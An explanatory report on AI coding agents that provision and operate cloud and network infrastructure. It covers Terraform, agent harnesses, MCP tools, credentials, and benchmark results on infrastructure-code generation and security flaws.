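# AI coding agents in infrastructure: provisioning, configuring and operating the full technology stack

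## What the technology stack is and how coding models came to work on it

AI coding agents are language models that work in a loop. The model writes a command or edits a file, a program around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next. Companies first offered these agents for writing application code. The same agents now also do infrastructure work, such as renting servers from cloud providers, configuring networks, installing applications, running databases and repairing services that have stopped working. An application's technology stack is everything it depends on when running: the network, the servers, the cloud services, the data stores, the steps that put a new version online, and the application code itself.

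A model trained on code can do this work because most of it consists of text. Engineers configure servers with files and commands, and cloud providers let customers control nearly everything through documented programming interfaces. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) argues that cloud management suits agents better than much ordinary software engineering does, because the tasks repeat, the documentation is extensive and the outcome is easier to check. Checking that a server exists is easy, but someone also has to think to check whether its firewall is open to the whole internet.

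### One web shop, from domain name to database

When a customer types the address of a small online mug shop, the browser first looks up the server's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). It sends the request to that address, which belongs to a network the shop rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Firewall rules there allow web requests from anyone, but database connections only from the shop's own server. A web server such as Caddy receives the request, handles the encryption and passes it to the application. The application runs in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to start. A larger shop spreads many containers over many machines and uses Kubernetes, a program that restarts or moves them when something fails. The application reads the price and stock of a blue mug from the database,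 fetches the photograph from the provider's file storage, and sends the page back.

The customer never sees the deployment pipeline, which tests each new version of the code, packages it in a container and puts it on the server. The customer also doesn't see the monitoring software, which collects logs and measurements and alerts someone by phone when orders stop.

| Layer | What the shop needs there | Who traditionally ran it |
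|---|---|---|
| Network | DNS records, address ranges, routes, firewall rules | Network engineers, with a security team approving the rules |
| Servers | Operating system, web server, certificates, updates | System administrators |
| Cloud services | Virtual machines, file storage, accounts and permissions | Cloud or platform engineers |
| Data stores | Tables, backups, access for the application | Database administrators and data engineers |
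| Deployment | Tests, container images, releases, a way back to the old version | Release or DevOps engineers |
| Application code | The shop itself | Software developers |

In a firm of three people, one person did all of this. Large organisations split the work, which causes its own problems. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes customers who divide responsibility by resource (compute, network, security, monitoring) and by role (deployment, diagnosis, repair), so each team changes a shared system but sees only part of it. People have coped by agreeing on hours for changes and making repairs by hand.

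### Infrastructure as code

An administrator who sets up a server by clicking through a web console leaves no record of the work except the server. Infrastructure as code starts from the record: an engineer writes in a text file which resources should exist, and a program creates or changes the real ones to match. Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is the most popular of these programs. In its language the mug shop's server takes five lines:

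```
resource "aws_instance" "shop" {
  ami           = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
  tags          = { Name = "mug-shop" }
}
```

The `ami` is the disk image the machine starts from, `instance_type` is the machine's size, and the tag is a label for human readers. The block contains no instructions for creating anything.

The engineer then runs `terraform plan`. According to *terraform plan command*, part of HashiCorp's Terraform manual, the program reads the current state of the resources it manages, compares it with the file and proposes the changes that would make the two match, without carrying them out. For the five lines above, the plan has one entry, a server to create. `terraform apply` makes a new plan, asks for approval and then sends the necessary requests to AWS.

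AWS returns an identifier for the new machine, such as `i-abcd1234`, and Terraform records it in a state file beside the name `aws_instance.shop`. Without this record, Terraform could not match the five lines to a server in the account. Early prototypes tagged the real resources instead, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, but some resources do not accept tags. Terraform also uses the state file to detect when a resource has been removed from the configuration. If someone deletes the five lines, the state file still lists the server, so the next plan proposes to destroy it. Applying that plan deletes the machine.

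The state file is plain JSON text and may contain passwords. HashiCorp's *State* warns users not to edit it by hand or put it in a version control system that lacks locking and access control. Teams keep it in shared storage with a lock so that two people cannot run Terraform on it at the same time.

A plan protects users only if they read it carefully, and it can become outdated. If a colleague changes the same system in the meantime, applying the configuration may do something different from what an earlier plan showed, which is why HashiCorp tells users to check the final plan again. Small edits can also have large effects. Yang and colleagues describe an engineer switching an Azure virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper type that the provider may take back. The edit changes one word in the file, but Azure cannot convert the existing machine, so Terraform destroys it and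 builds another.

Terraform is a declarative tool, meaning that the engineer describes the desired end state. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) defines an imperative tool as one where the engineer specifies the sequence of commands that leads to that state. It gives the example of the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets developers define infrastructure in a programming language such as Python, with loops and conditions. The label is a little loose, because the CDK program produces a template that describes the desired resources. Ansible, which mostly configures the inside of machines, is somewhere between the two. An Ansible file lists tasks in order, but a task describes a result, such as a link at a certain path with a certain owner in an example from *DocCGen* (2024).

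### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. If the owner of the mug shop asks it to put the shop online, it can write out the steps, but the owner has to perform them. As Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "You become its hands". The model gets no information about what happened on the server and has to infer it.

A harness closes this gap. Anthropic uses the word for the layer around the model that provides tools and manages the model's context, the text it works from. Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness. The model outputs a request, such as a command to run or a file to open. The harness executes it and adds the output to the context, and the model then produces its next request. The cycle ends when the model returns an answer without a request. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs failing tests by running them, reading the errors, searching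 for the relevant files, reading and editing those files, and running the tests again.

The loop works the same way on infrastructure. Kouka (2026) describes in *How I Deploy My SaaS With an AI Agent* how he puts a subscription web service online. He tells the agent in a sentence which two addresses should work and asks it to check that both respond. The agent creates the DNS records, copies a web server configuration file to the machine, tests the configuration before it goes live, reloads the web server, then requests the page and checks the status code. When a step fails, the agent reads the error, changes what caused it and tries again. Kouka approves each command but no longer works through the steps himself.

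How well an agent repairs its own mistakes depends a good deal on the error messages it receives. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) fed Terraform's errors back to the models that had written the files. A small model often stayed stuck on an invented setting because the message showed that the setting did not belong there but did not include the correct name. Errors from a live cloud can be vaguer. Li and colleagues point out that when a provider rejects an operation, the cause may be stale information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or somebody else's unfinished change, and the agent has to work out which.

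### Files, shell commands and tools

Every action an agent takes on a cloud becomes a call to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the provider's computers accept. The agent can make these calls through infrastructure files it writes, shell commands or ready-made tools.

When an agent edits a Terraform configuration and runs the plan, a person can review both before anything changes, but shell commands take effect at once. Kouka still prefers shell commands, ranking the command line first, direct API calls second, tools third and the browser last, because a command-line program prints text, provides help on request and signals failure with an exit code. AWS engineers observed that agents tend to use the command line where the CDK or a template would serve better, and that the result works in a demonstration but isn't ready for production. AWS was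 launching a product when it made that remark, but the objection is sound. A server that an agent created by command appears in no file, so the next engineer to run `terraform plan` will not find it there. This matters less for one developer with a small system than for a company with forty teams.

Agents mostly get ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Anthropic developed it because every new data source had required its own custom connection to a model, according to its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Under the protocol, a company runs an MCP server for its product, and any agent that supports the standard can use it. In the protocol's first version, the server presents a list of tools, which the model can then call (Willison, 2024). A call is a short structured message with the tool's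 name and its arguments. For example, a tool for creating databases might take a name and a region.

In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol changed it so that a tool can more easily pause to ask the user a question. The server replies that it needs input, and the agent's software repeats the call with the answer attached. The head of product at Supabase, a database host, said in the announcement that the company plans to use this to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or to approve a query that would delete data (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

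Tools vary widely in scope. The AWS server includes one, `call_aws`, that can execute any of more than 15,000 API operations, which gives an agent about as much reach as a command line.

An agent can also click through a provider's web console, as people do. Yang and colleagues compared prototype agents on Azure by having each create virtual machines in three increasingly difficult tasks. The shell agent succeeded every time and took 1.6 steps on average. The browser agent succeeded in a third of the trials and averaged 46 steps. Both used GPT-4-generation models, so the success rates are out of date, but a console still takes many clicks to do what one command does.

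### Credentials and permissions

A provider decides whether to carry out a request by checking its credential, a secret string, such as a password, key or token, that proves whom the program is acting for. Permissions then determine what that identity may do, such as read the files in one storage folder or delete any database in the account. AWS calls its system for this Identity and Access Management (IAM).

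An agent usually acts under its user's identity. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can run any command its user could run in the same terminal. Similarly, `call_aws` uses the user's existing AWS credentials. If the mug shop's owner can delete the order database, an agent with the owner's credentials can too. Security engineers therefore try to follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an account only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it requires them. This limits the blast radius, which is everything that one wrong action or stolen credential can damage. AWS lets an administrator restrict the MCP server to read-only access even when its user has permission to make changes, and it logs every API call.

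Agents also write permissions, and AWS found that they write them far broader than necessary.

The harness adds its own control. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a second program screens most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. This control operates on the user's side, so a valid key does not show the provider whether anyone approved the request.

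### From completing files to operating clouds

Language models began working on infrastructure by writing its configuration files. In *Automated Code generation for Information Technology Tasks in YAML* (2023), Pujar and colleagues trained a family of models named Wisdom to write Ansible tasks from plain-language prompts. The models had 350 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. After further training on files from the Ansible community, one model produced output that fitted Ansible's format about 98 per cent of the time and matched the reference answer exactly about 29 per cent of the time. These scores assessed only the text, and a file that fits the format can still do the wrong thing to a server. *A Survey of using Large Language Models for Generating Infrastructure as Code* (2024) reports that Wisdom beat OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen on all four measures,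 but Pujar and colleagues claimed only that it performed "equally or better".

General models' programming skill did not fully carry over to infrastructure code. GPT-4 solved 86.6 per cent of a set of Python problems but 19.36 per cent of the Terraform tasks in the IaC-Eval benchmark. Both Jouini and Tarasova et al. took this gap as a starting point.

Once models had access to a terminal, they could run the files they wrote and try to correct them when they failed. The pattern comes from ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues published in 2023, in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation of the result. By June 2025, Yang and colleagues had built working prototypes that ran their own commands against Azure and sometimes used the error logs to correct their mistakes.

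Providers then began opening their services to agents. AWS (2025) previewed its MCP server in November 2025 and suggested that users ask their assistants to host websites, create servers or set alarms; AWS (2026) made it generally available on 6 May 2026. A week earlier, Cloudflare (2026), which provides DNS and hosting, had removed the need for a person to open the account, enter the card number and copy the access token. Under a protocol that Cloudflare designed with the payment company Stripe, an agent can do all of this itself, buy a domain and deploy an application to it. The user still has to accept the terms of service, and Stripe caps spending at 100 dollars a month per provider unless the user raises the limit.

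### Acting on a system that is live and shared

A programmer who dislikes an agent's edit to the shop's code can restore the old file before customers see the new one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) helps explain why infrastructure is different by classifying actions according to whether they can be undone. An agent's own context can always be returned to an earlier point by cutting off the later text, but the outside world can be restored only if the action allows it. Some actions, such as reading a log, change nothing. Others can't be reversed exactly but can be compensated for. If the agent rents a server by mistake, for example, the owner can delete it and pay for the hours used. An action is irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much, as when the agent deletes the mug shop's order table and nobody kept a backup.

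Claude Code's undo function has the same limit. It takes a snapshot of each file before an edit and can restore the file, but Anthropic says snapshots cannot undo actions on databases, APIs and deployments.

Other people and programs also change the live system while the agent works. Li and colleagues describe two agents with conflicting orders for the same virtual machine. One must remove it permanently, and the other must replace it by destroying and recreating it. Both agents follow their instructions, but the result depends on which one destroys the machine first. If the replacing agent does, the removing agent's request fails because there is no machine, and the agent retries until it destroys the replacement. If the removing agent does, the replacing agent finds the machine missing and creates a new one, despite the order to remove it. Terraform's lock would not help, because it covers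 only runs that share a state file.

Li and colleagues propose a layer between agents and the provider that checks each operation against everyone else's before it goes through. They have so far tried it on one set of Azure operations. They argue that even a better model, though it would plan better, would still have to guess the other agent's order, because the provider's error message does not contain it.

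## Provisioning cloud resources

Provisioning means creating the resources a system needs, such as a server, a database, a network or an account, and giving them the right settings. An agent that does this with infrastructure as code starts from a request in ordinary language. It works out which resources the request calls for, looks up how the provider describes them, and writes a file that defines them. It then runs the file through a series of checks, or gates, and corrects it whenever a gate fails. The early gates check only the text and take seconds, but deployment creates real resources, which can take minutes and costs money.

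### A database that should have been private

Suppose the mug shop's owner asks for a private PostgreSQL database for the orders, meaning that only the shop's own server may connect to it. The agent writes this Terraform configuration:

```
resource "aws_security_group" "db" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
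  engine                      = "postgres"
  instance_class              = "db.t4g.micro"
  allocated_storage           = 20
  username                    = "shop"
  manage_master_user_password = true
  publicly_accessible         = true
  vpc_security_group_ids      = [aws_security_group.db.id]
}
```

The `ingress` block is a firewall rule that opens port 5432, PostgreSQL's default port, to every address on the internet (`0.0.0.0/0`). With `publicly_accessible = true`, AWS also gives the database a public address. If the surrounding network has a route to the internet, as AWS's default network does, anyone on the internet can try passwords on the shop's order database.

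| Gate | What it checks | A mistake it stops | The open database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Brackets, quotation marks, layout | A missing closing bracket | Passes |
| Provider schema | Names and types of settings, against the provider's list | `public = true`, a setting that AWS databases do not have | Passes |
| Plan | References, and changes against the current state | A reference to a file that does not exist | Passes, though the plan lists the open settings |
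| Policy | Planned changes, against written rules | A publicly readable storage bucket | Fails, if someone has written the rule |
| Deployment | Whether the provider can create the resources | An outdated disk image | Passes |
| Match with intent | The result, against the request | A database of the wrong kind | Fails, if the test covers "private" |

Terraform's checks cannot catch the mistake, because `true` is a legal value and some customers want a public database. A person who reads the plan carefully could still catch it.

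For the policy check, an organisation writes its rules as code. Many teams use Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks any change that would make an AWS storage bucket publicly readable. A similar rule for databases would catch the shop's mistake before the database is created. But someone has to write that rule first, and the owner of a small shop probably hasn't. Checkov, an open-source scanner, partly solves this problem by providing ready-made rules.

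Without such a rule, AWS creates the database and reports success. Deployment does catch some other errors. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that a file with an outdated disk image can pass every check made before deployment and fail only when the provider tries to use it. The remaining step is to compare the result with the request. A test that only looks for a running PostgreSQL database will pass even if the database accepts outside connections. A better test tries to connect from the shop's server, which must succeed, and from a machine outside the shop's network, which must fail. This catches the open database, but only after it has been online for a while.

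### First attempts and error messages

Benchmarks for this work apply different gates, so their percentages do not measure the same thing. IaC-Eval (Kon and colleagues, 2024) contains 458 requests for AWS infrastructure in Terraform. Each request comes with a Rego rule that describes an acceptable answer, so the policy gate checks intent. The benchmark did not test deployment. GPT-4 scored 19.36 per cent on it, but that result is now out of date.

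Zhang and colleagues added deployment testing with DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 tasks that draw on 58 AWS services. Every answer has to work in a real AWS account. They chose CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool, because AWS groups everything a template creates into a "stack", and deleting the stack clears the account for the next test. A failed Terraform run, by contrast, can leave half-built resources behind. The tasks are also larger than those in IaC-Eval, averaging seven resources per template instead of four.

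The reference answers came from public templates, many of which had problems. Of the 465 templates with valid syntax, 200 passed deployment testing. Templates often depend on something in their author's account, so a low deployment rate isn't unique to language models.

On the first attempt, the six models in the study deployed between 20.8 and 30.2 per cent of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues then put each model in a loop called IaCGen, which checks a template's format, then its schema, and then deploys it. After a failure, IaCGen first gives the model only the name of the stage that failed. If the template still fails after two such hints, IaCGen provides the full error message, up to four times per stage.

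| Model | Deployed on attempt 1 | By attempt 5 | By attempt 10 | By attempt 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 53.6% | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |

Most of the gain came from the full error messages, which added 28 to 51 percentage points depending on the model, compared with 5 to 18 for the vague hints. Keeping the whole conversation in the model's context also helped. When Claude 3.5 was given only its latest template and the latest error, it tended to repeat mistakes it had already corrected, and needed 5.41 attempts on average instead of 4.55.

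The paper reports that all six models passed 90 per cent within 25 attempts, but they needed help from a cloud engineer. The engineer had the correct templates at hand and wrote hints, such as the exact address range to add to a network, for errors that the models could not fix. The most common error was leaving a parameter blank, such as the name of an access key or network, as though the user already had one and would fill it in. The engineer's usual hint was to create the missing resource in the template itself.

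Tarasova and colleagues tested models on changing existing infrastructure code, which engineers do more often than starting from scratch. Their benchmark, SWE-InfraBench, has 100 such edits to projects written with the AWS CDK in Python. The model receives the whole project, about ten files on average, and an instruction such as adding a web address that accepts new items. The tests examine the CloudFormation template that the edited project produces, without deploying it.

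Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 34 of 100 edits correct. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its newest models date from spring 2025, so the results don't reflect the current state of the art. They still show how much a single attempt understates a model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47 per cent of the tasks at least once in five independent attempts, and Claude 3.7 reached 64 per cent when given a second attempt and the full test output.

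Tarasova and colleagues warn that this last figure may be too optimistic, because the test output often contained the exact value that the test expected, so the model could copy it without understanding why it was right. Zhang and colleagues relied on AWS's own error messages, which don't contain the expected values, so their gains are better evidence of what an agent can do with a real cloud. Extra documentation raised Claude 3.5's score from 56 to 65 per cent on the second attempt, but GPT-4.1's fell from 48 to 26 per cent.

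### Missing documentation and missing rules

In a July 2026 verifier-first study, Jouini updated 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks to current versions of Terraform and AWS. He ran every answer through three checks (`terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and the task's Rego rule) and counted the failures at each check separately. A task passes only if its answer passes all three.

| Model and help | Passed | Failed at schema | Failed at plan | Failed at policy |
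|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B alone | 14.0% | 144 | 7 | 9 |
| with documentation search | 45.7% | 66 | 14 | 21 |
| with search and retries | 62.9% | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-4o alone | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| with documentation tools | 70.4% | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| with tools and retries | 84.4% | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| with tools, retries and the Rego rule | 93.0% | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62.4% | 28 | 14 | 28 |

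Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model that runs on the user's own hardware, mostly failed at the schema without documentation because it invented settings. Documentation fixed many of these errors. The model passed 32.8 per cent of the tasks when given pages chosen in advance and 45.7 per cent when it could search while writing, because it could look up nested settings and dependencies as it came across them.

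GPT-4o solved 83 per cent of the tasks within two attempts, but nearly all the others remained unsolved after four. Jouini also had GPT-5.4 read the small model's errors and rewrite its instructions, which raised the score with documentation search from 45.7 to 53.2 per cent. The new instructions included rules an engineer could list by hand, such as that passwords for an AWS caching service need 16 to 128 characters.

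GPT-4o's policy failures rose from 9 to 14 when it was allowed to retry, because some files that had failed the schema check now passed it and then failed the policy check.

Jouini then gave GPT-4o the text of each rule, and 11 of the 14 policy failures disappeared. Many of these rules required an arbitrary name that the request had never mentioned, such as the label `example` on a storage bucket, so the benchmark marked sound infrastructure as wrong. The last three failures also came from defective rules. The 93 per cent score is therefore weak evidence of GPT-4o's limits, and it isn't comparable with the other scores because the model had seen the rules. The result does suggest that companies can help an agent by giving it their rules before it starts, since those rules also contain requirements that individual requests don't mention, such as encryption or a cost label on every resource.

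Permissions were the hardest area for GPT-4o even when it was shown the rule, and it passed 72 per cent of the tasks. AWS describes permissions in small JSON documents that a Terraform file has to embed exactly and that other resources refer to.

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these studies, but Jouini tested it without documentation or retries. Together, these added 43 points to GPT-4o's score, so GPT-5.4's 62.4 per cent probably understates what an agent built on it would achieve. Jouini also did not deploy anything. Pulumi, which makes an infrastructure-as-code tool for ordinary programming languages, has built a broader benchmark, InfraBench. It is keeping the benchmark internal for now, according to its *The Agentic Infrastructure Era*, so outsiders cannot check how much newer models have improved on it.

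### Security flaws in templates that deploy

Zhang and colleagues used Checkov to scan the IaCGen templates that AWS had accepted. On average, the templates satisfied 75.3 per cent of the security rules, but only 8.4 per cent of them satisfied every rule that applied. For the best model, DeepSeek-V3, the figure was 11.5 per cent. More than half of the failures came from three kinds of resource: storage buckets, Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) and the security groups that act as firewalls.

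A template fails the Checkov scan if it breaks a single rule, and the rules vary a lot in weight. Some forbid a firewall that admits the whole internet, while others require access logs on a bucket, and missing logs don't give anyone access. The failure rate therefore doesn't mean that more than nine in ten templates were open to attack. Comparing the models with people would also require the same scan of templates that people wrote. Still, the models received no feedback about security, and they improved at deployment, which the loop did check.

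Khan and colleagues found similar flaws when they examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on IaC-Eval. The model often wrote firewall rules that were too open and sometimes left out encryption. Showing it earlier solutions to similar tasks did not reliably fix these flaws.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the templates matched the requests, using a random sample of 51 tasks. A cloud engineer listed the resources and settings each request required. On average, 58.8 per cent of the templates contained all the required resources, 40.5 per cent had all the required settings, and 25.2 per cent had both. Jouini's findings suggest that the settings figure may be too low, because a strict list can count a harmless choice as an error. Strictness is less likely to explain the resources figure. If a request calls for a database and a backup but the template creates only the database, AWS will deploy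 it without any error, and the owner may not notice that the backup is missing until she needs it.

### Typed plans and constrained decoding

Khan and colleagues tried to make some of these errors impossible to write. Their system, MACOG, divides the job among several agents with fixed roles, all running on a general model without extra training. One of them, the Architect, first turns the request into a plan that is independent of Terraform's language. For the mug shop, the plan might look roughly like this:

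```
resource  shop     kind: server
resource  orders   kind: database   effects: encrypt_at_rest, private
edge      shop connects to orders   protocol: tcp   port: 5432
```

Khan and colleagues call this an infrastructure intermediate representation. It is a graph P = ⟨V, E, S⟩, where V is the set of resources, E the dependencies and connections between them, and S the requirements, such as a budget or a region where the data must stay. The plan is typed, meaning each kind of resource has a fixed list of fields and each field takes only values of a certain type. A program can therefore check the plan before anyone writes Terraform. The program rejects a plan if a required field is missing, or if two resources depend on each other, since Terraform could not create either one first. Later checks have to confirm the effects the plan declares, such as `encrypt_at_rest`.

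A second agent fills in what the chosen provider and region require. A compiler then writes the skeleton of the Terraform file, including the required fields of every resource, and the model completes it under constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with probabilities. Constrained decoding removes every candidate that would violate Terraform's grammar or the provider's schema. Inside a database block, the model can write `publicly_accessible` but not `public =`, because no such setting exists. This prevents the invented settings that made Jouini's small model fail so often.

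After `publicly_accessible =`, however, both `true` and `false` are allowed. MACOG relies on a later agent to catch the open database by running the file through OPA and scanners such as Checkov. Before these scans, a program translates the finished file back into a plan and compares it with the original to make sure that nothing was lost. When a check fails, MACOG passes on the exact rule and field, and a fixed table of repairs converts them into a small edit. The rest of the file stays unchanged, whereas a model given a prose description of the error tends to rewrite parts that already worked. All of this assumes a correct plan. If the Architect overlooks the word "private", the translation check compares the file with a plan that has the same gap, and only a general rule against public databases can still catch the error.

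On IaC-Eval, GPT-5 reportedly solved 54.9 per cent of the tasks when it could see similar solved examples, and 74.0 per cent when it ran inside MACOG. Khan and colleagues also tested MACOG with one component removed at a time. The score fell to 56.9 per cent without the sandbox, where MACOG tries out the plan and the deployment, to 61.5 without the security agent, and to 64.9 without constrained decoding.

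These numbers may be unreliable because the caption above the main results still describes the MACOG column as "placeholder values". The baselines also look strange, since GPT-5 with a few examples in its prompt scored 12.5 per cent, less than GPT-4 scored in 2024. The ranking of the components is plausible because it is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found about the value of real deployment errors, but other researchers should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

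### Reviewable code or direct commands

An agent can also skip the file and create the database with a single command or MCP tool call. This works well for simple jobs, as Yang and colleagues showed with a shell agent on Azure. The agent has no project to set up or state file to maintain, and the provider responds immediately.

An agent that calls AWS directly instead of writing a configuration file skips the plan and the policy check. If it requests a public database, AWS will reject a misspelt option but otherwise create what the command describes. The company can still limit the agent's permissions and test the result. A file also records why the database exists, and the team can use it later to build an identical copy for testing.

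Pulumi sells infrastructure as code, so it has a commercial interest in agents using it, and by its own count they already make a fifth of the deployments on its platform. But it now also offers a command, `pulumi do`, that creates, changes or deletes a single resource without a project, even one as large as a Kubernetes cluster. Pulumi presents this as a starting point, from which an agent moves to a full project when single commands no longer suffice.

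Pulumi also argues that agents write better infrastructure code in Python or TypeScript than in a specialized language such as Terraform's. It says models have trained on a lot of production-quality Python, while most public code in infrastructure languages comes from tutorials. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The edits in SWE-InfraBench were in Python, and the models still failed most of them, often because they used the wrong properties for an AWS resource, which fluency in Python does not prevent. None of these studies tested the same models on the same tasks in both kinds of language, which would be needed to settle the question.

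A direct command is fine for a resource that will be deleted the same day, but a configuration file is worth having for anything another person will have to maintain. Agents have weakened the main argument against writing one, which was that it took an engineer much longer than clicking through a console. An agent can write the file about as quickly as the command. If it has already created a resource directly, it can still write the file and import the resource into Terraform's state.

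### Accounts that agents open

Either way, the agent needs an account with a provider. According to Cloudflare, the process has three parts when an agent opens an account itself through Cloudflare's protocol with Stripe. The agent first runs a command to get a catalogue of services, then chooses what it needs. Next, Stripe, where the user has already signed in, confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns a credential for the agent. Otherwise, the user must grant access in the browser. For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that stands in for the card, so the agent never sees the card number.

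Stripe has since extended this to 49 providers (Banna, *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*). Users can set a different spending limit for each provider and keep separate credentials for development and production. Agents work in development by default, so if the mug shop's agent misunderstands an instruction, it should damage only a test copy. A spending limit would not prevent the open database, because it costs about as much as a private one.

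Cloudflare's second offer, described in *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026), dated 19 June, does not need a user at the start. If an agent tries to publish a program without credentials, Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, prints a hint to repeat the command with `--temporary`. The program then goes online in a temporary account, where the agent can test it and publish corrected versions. The account and everything in it expire unless a person claims the account within 60 minutes. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026) notes that the expiry limits the risk from unattended resources.

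Cloudflare built temporary accounts for agents that run in the background, because a browser sign-in page annoys a developer at the screen but stops an agent working alone. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Willison (2026) had GPT-5.5 build a small tool that follows web redirects and publish it using a temporary account. The feature worked as advertised, and he remarked that it is just as useful to people.

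Pulumi's *Agent accounts* describes a similar feature, which is still in preview. When Pulumi's command-line program detects that an agent is running it and finds no credentials, it creates a free temporary account, prints a link that a person can use later to claim the account, and continues with the command. The account covers only Pulumi's own service, which records what the agent has created, so the agent still needs AWS credentials to create a database on AWS.

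## Configuring networks

A router joins networks together and passes packets, the small units in which data travels, from one to the next. For each packet, it looks up the destination address in a table and sends the packet out through the matching interface, usually a socket with a cable in it. Engineers enter commands to decide what goes into this table and which packets the router drops. The saved commands are the router's configuration. A cloud provider runs the physical routers, so its customers write only rules like the firewall block in the Terraform file above. A company with its own offices, warehouses or data centres still has to configure the routers there.

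Suppose the mug shop has grown and keeps its order database in a server room of its own. The router in front of that room might contain these lines, in the command language of Cisco, a large maker of network equipment:

```
interface Ethernet0/0
 ip address 10.0.5.1 255.255.255.0
 ip access-group INTERNAL in

router ospf 1
 network 10.0.5.0 0.0.0.255 area 0

ip access-list extended INTERNAL
 10 permit ip 10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255 any
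```

The first block gives the interface an address and applies an access list named `INTERNAL` to every packet that arrives there. An access list is an ordered list of rules that permit or deny packets. This one permits packets from any address that begins with 10, and the router drops all others because every Cisco access list ends with an implicit rule that denies the rest. In slash notation, `10.0.0.0/8` covers all 16.8 million addresses that begin with 10, and `10.1.2.0/24` covers the 256 addresses that begin with 10.1.2.

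The middle block enables a routing protocol, which routers use to exchange information about which networks they can reach. Without one, an engineer would have to enter every path by hand. Routers that use RIP, the oldest common protocol, announce how many hops away each network is, and their neighbours choose the path with the fewest hops. Routers that use OSPF share the state and cost of their links, and each calculates the lowest-cost paths from the resulting map. BGP carries routes between separate organisations, such as the shop and its internet provider, and lets each choose routes by policy. Engineers often write these policies as route maps, which are ordered rules that accept, reject or alter route announcements, much as an access list filters packets.

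A router checks whether it can carry out a command, but it has no record of what the engineer wants the whole network to do. If someone gives the warehouse the range `10.1.3.0/24`, which the card terminals in the shop already use, the warehouse router accepts the address and announces the range through OSPF. Routers closer to the warehouse then send traffic meant for the terminals there, and no device reports an error.

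Even correct commands can disrupt a network when an agent runs them a second time. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gives the example of a script that first silences OSPF on all interfaces and then turns it back on for one. This works on a new router, but on a live one the first command briefly silences OSPF on a working link, and the neighbouring router may drop the connection before the second command restores it.

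### Where the new rule goes

The shop's owner now asks an agent to block `10.1.2.0/24`, the guest Wi-Fi in the showroom. The agent can write the rule easily, but it also has to choose where to put it:

```
After the existing rule
 10 permit ip 10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255 any
 20 deny   ip 10.1.2.0 0.0.0.255 any

Before the existing rule
  5 deny   ip 10.1.2.0 0.0.0.255 any
 10 permit ip 10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255 any
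```

A router reads an access list from the top and stops at the first rule that matches. In the first version, a packet from a guest's phone matches rule 10, so the router lets it through without checking the new rule, number 20. In the second version, the new rule is number 5, so the packet matches it first and the router drops it. The router accepts either version without reporting an error. If the agent leaves out the number, Cisco's software puts the rule at the end, where it has no effect.

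A capable model should get this case right, because nobody asks for a rule that has no effect. But suppose the list already starts with a rule that permits `10.1.2.7`, a till that uses the same Wi-Fi. The till will lose its connection if the agent puts the new rule first, but will keep working if the agent puts it second. The owner's request fits both, and knowing more about networks wouldn't help the agent choose, so it has to ask her.

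*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if models stop inventing settings, they still won't know what the user intended but didn't say. Its prototype, Clarify, therefore finds out what the user meant before adding a new rule to an existing list. GPT-4 writes the rule without regard to the rest of the list, along with a short formal description that the user checks. Batfish, a program that calculates from configuration files how a network will behave, confirms that the rule matches the description. A component called the disambiguator then looks for an input that two placements of the rule would treat differently and asks the user which result she wants. For the mug shop, the question would be whether a packet from `10.1.2.7` should get through.

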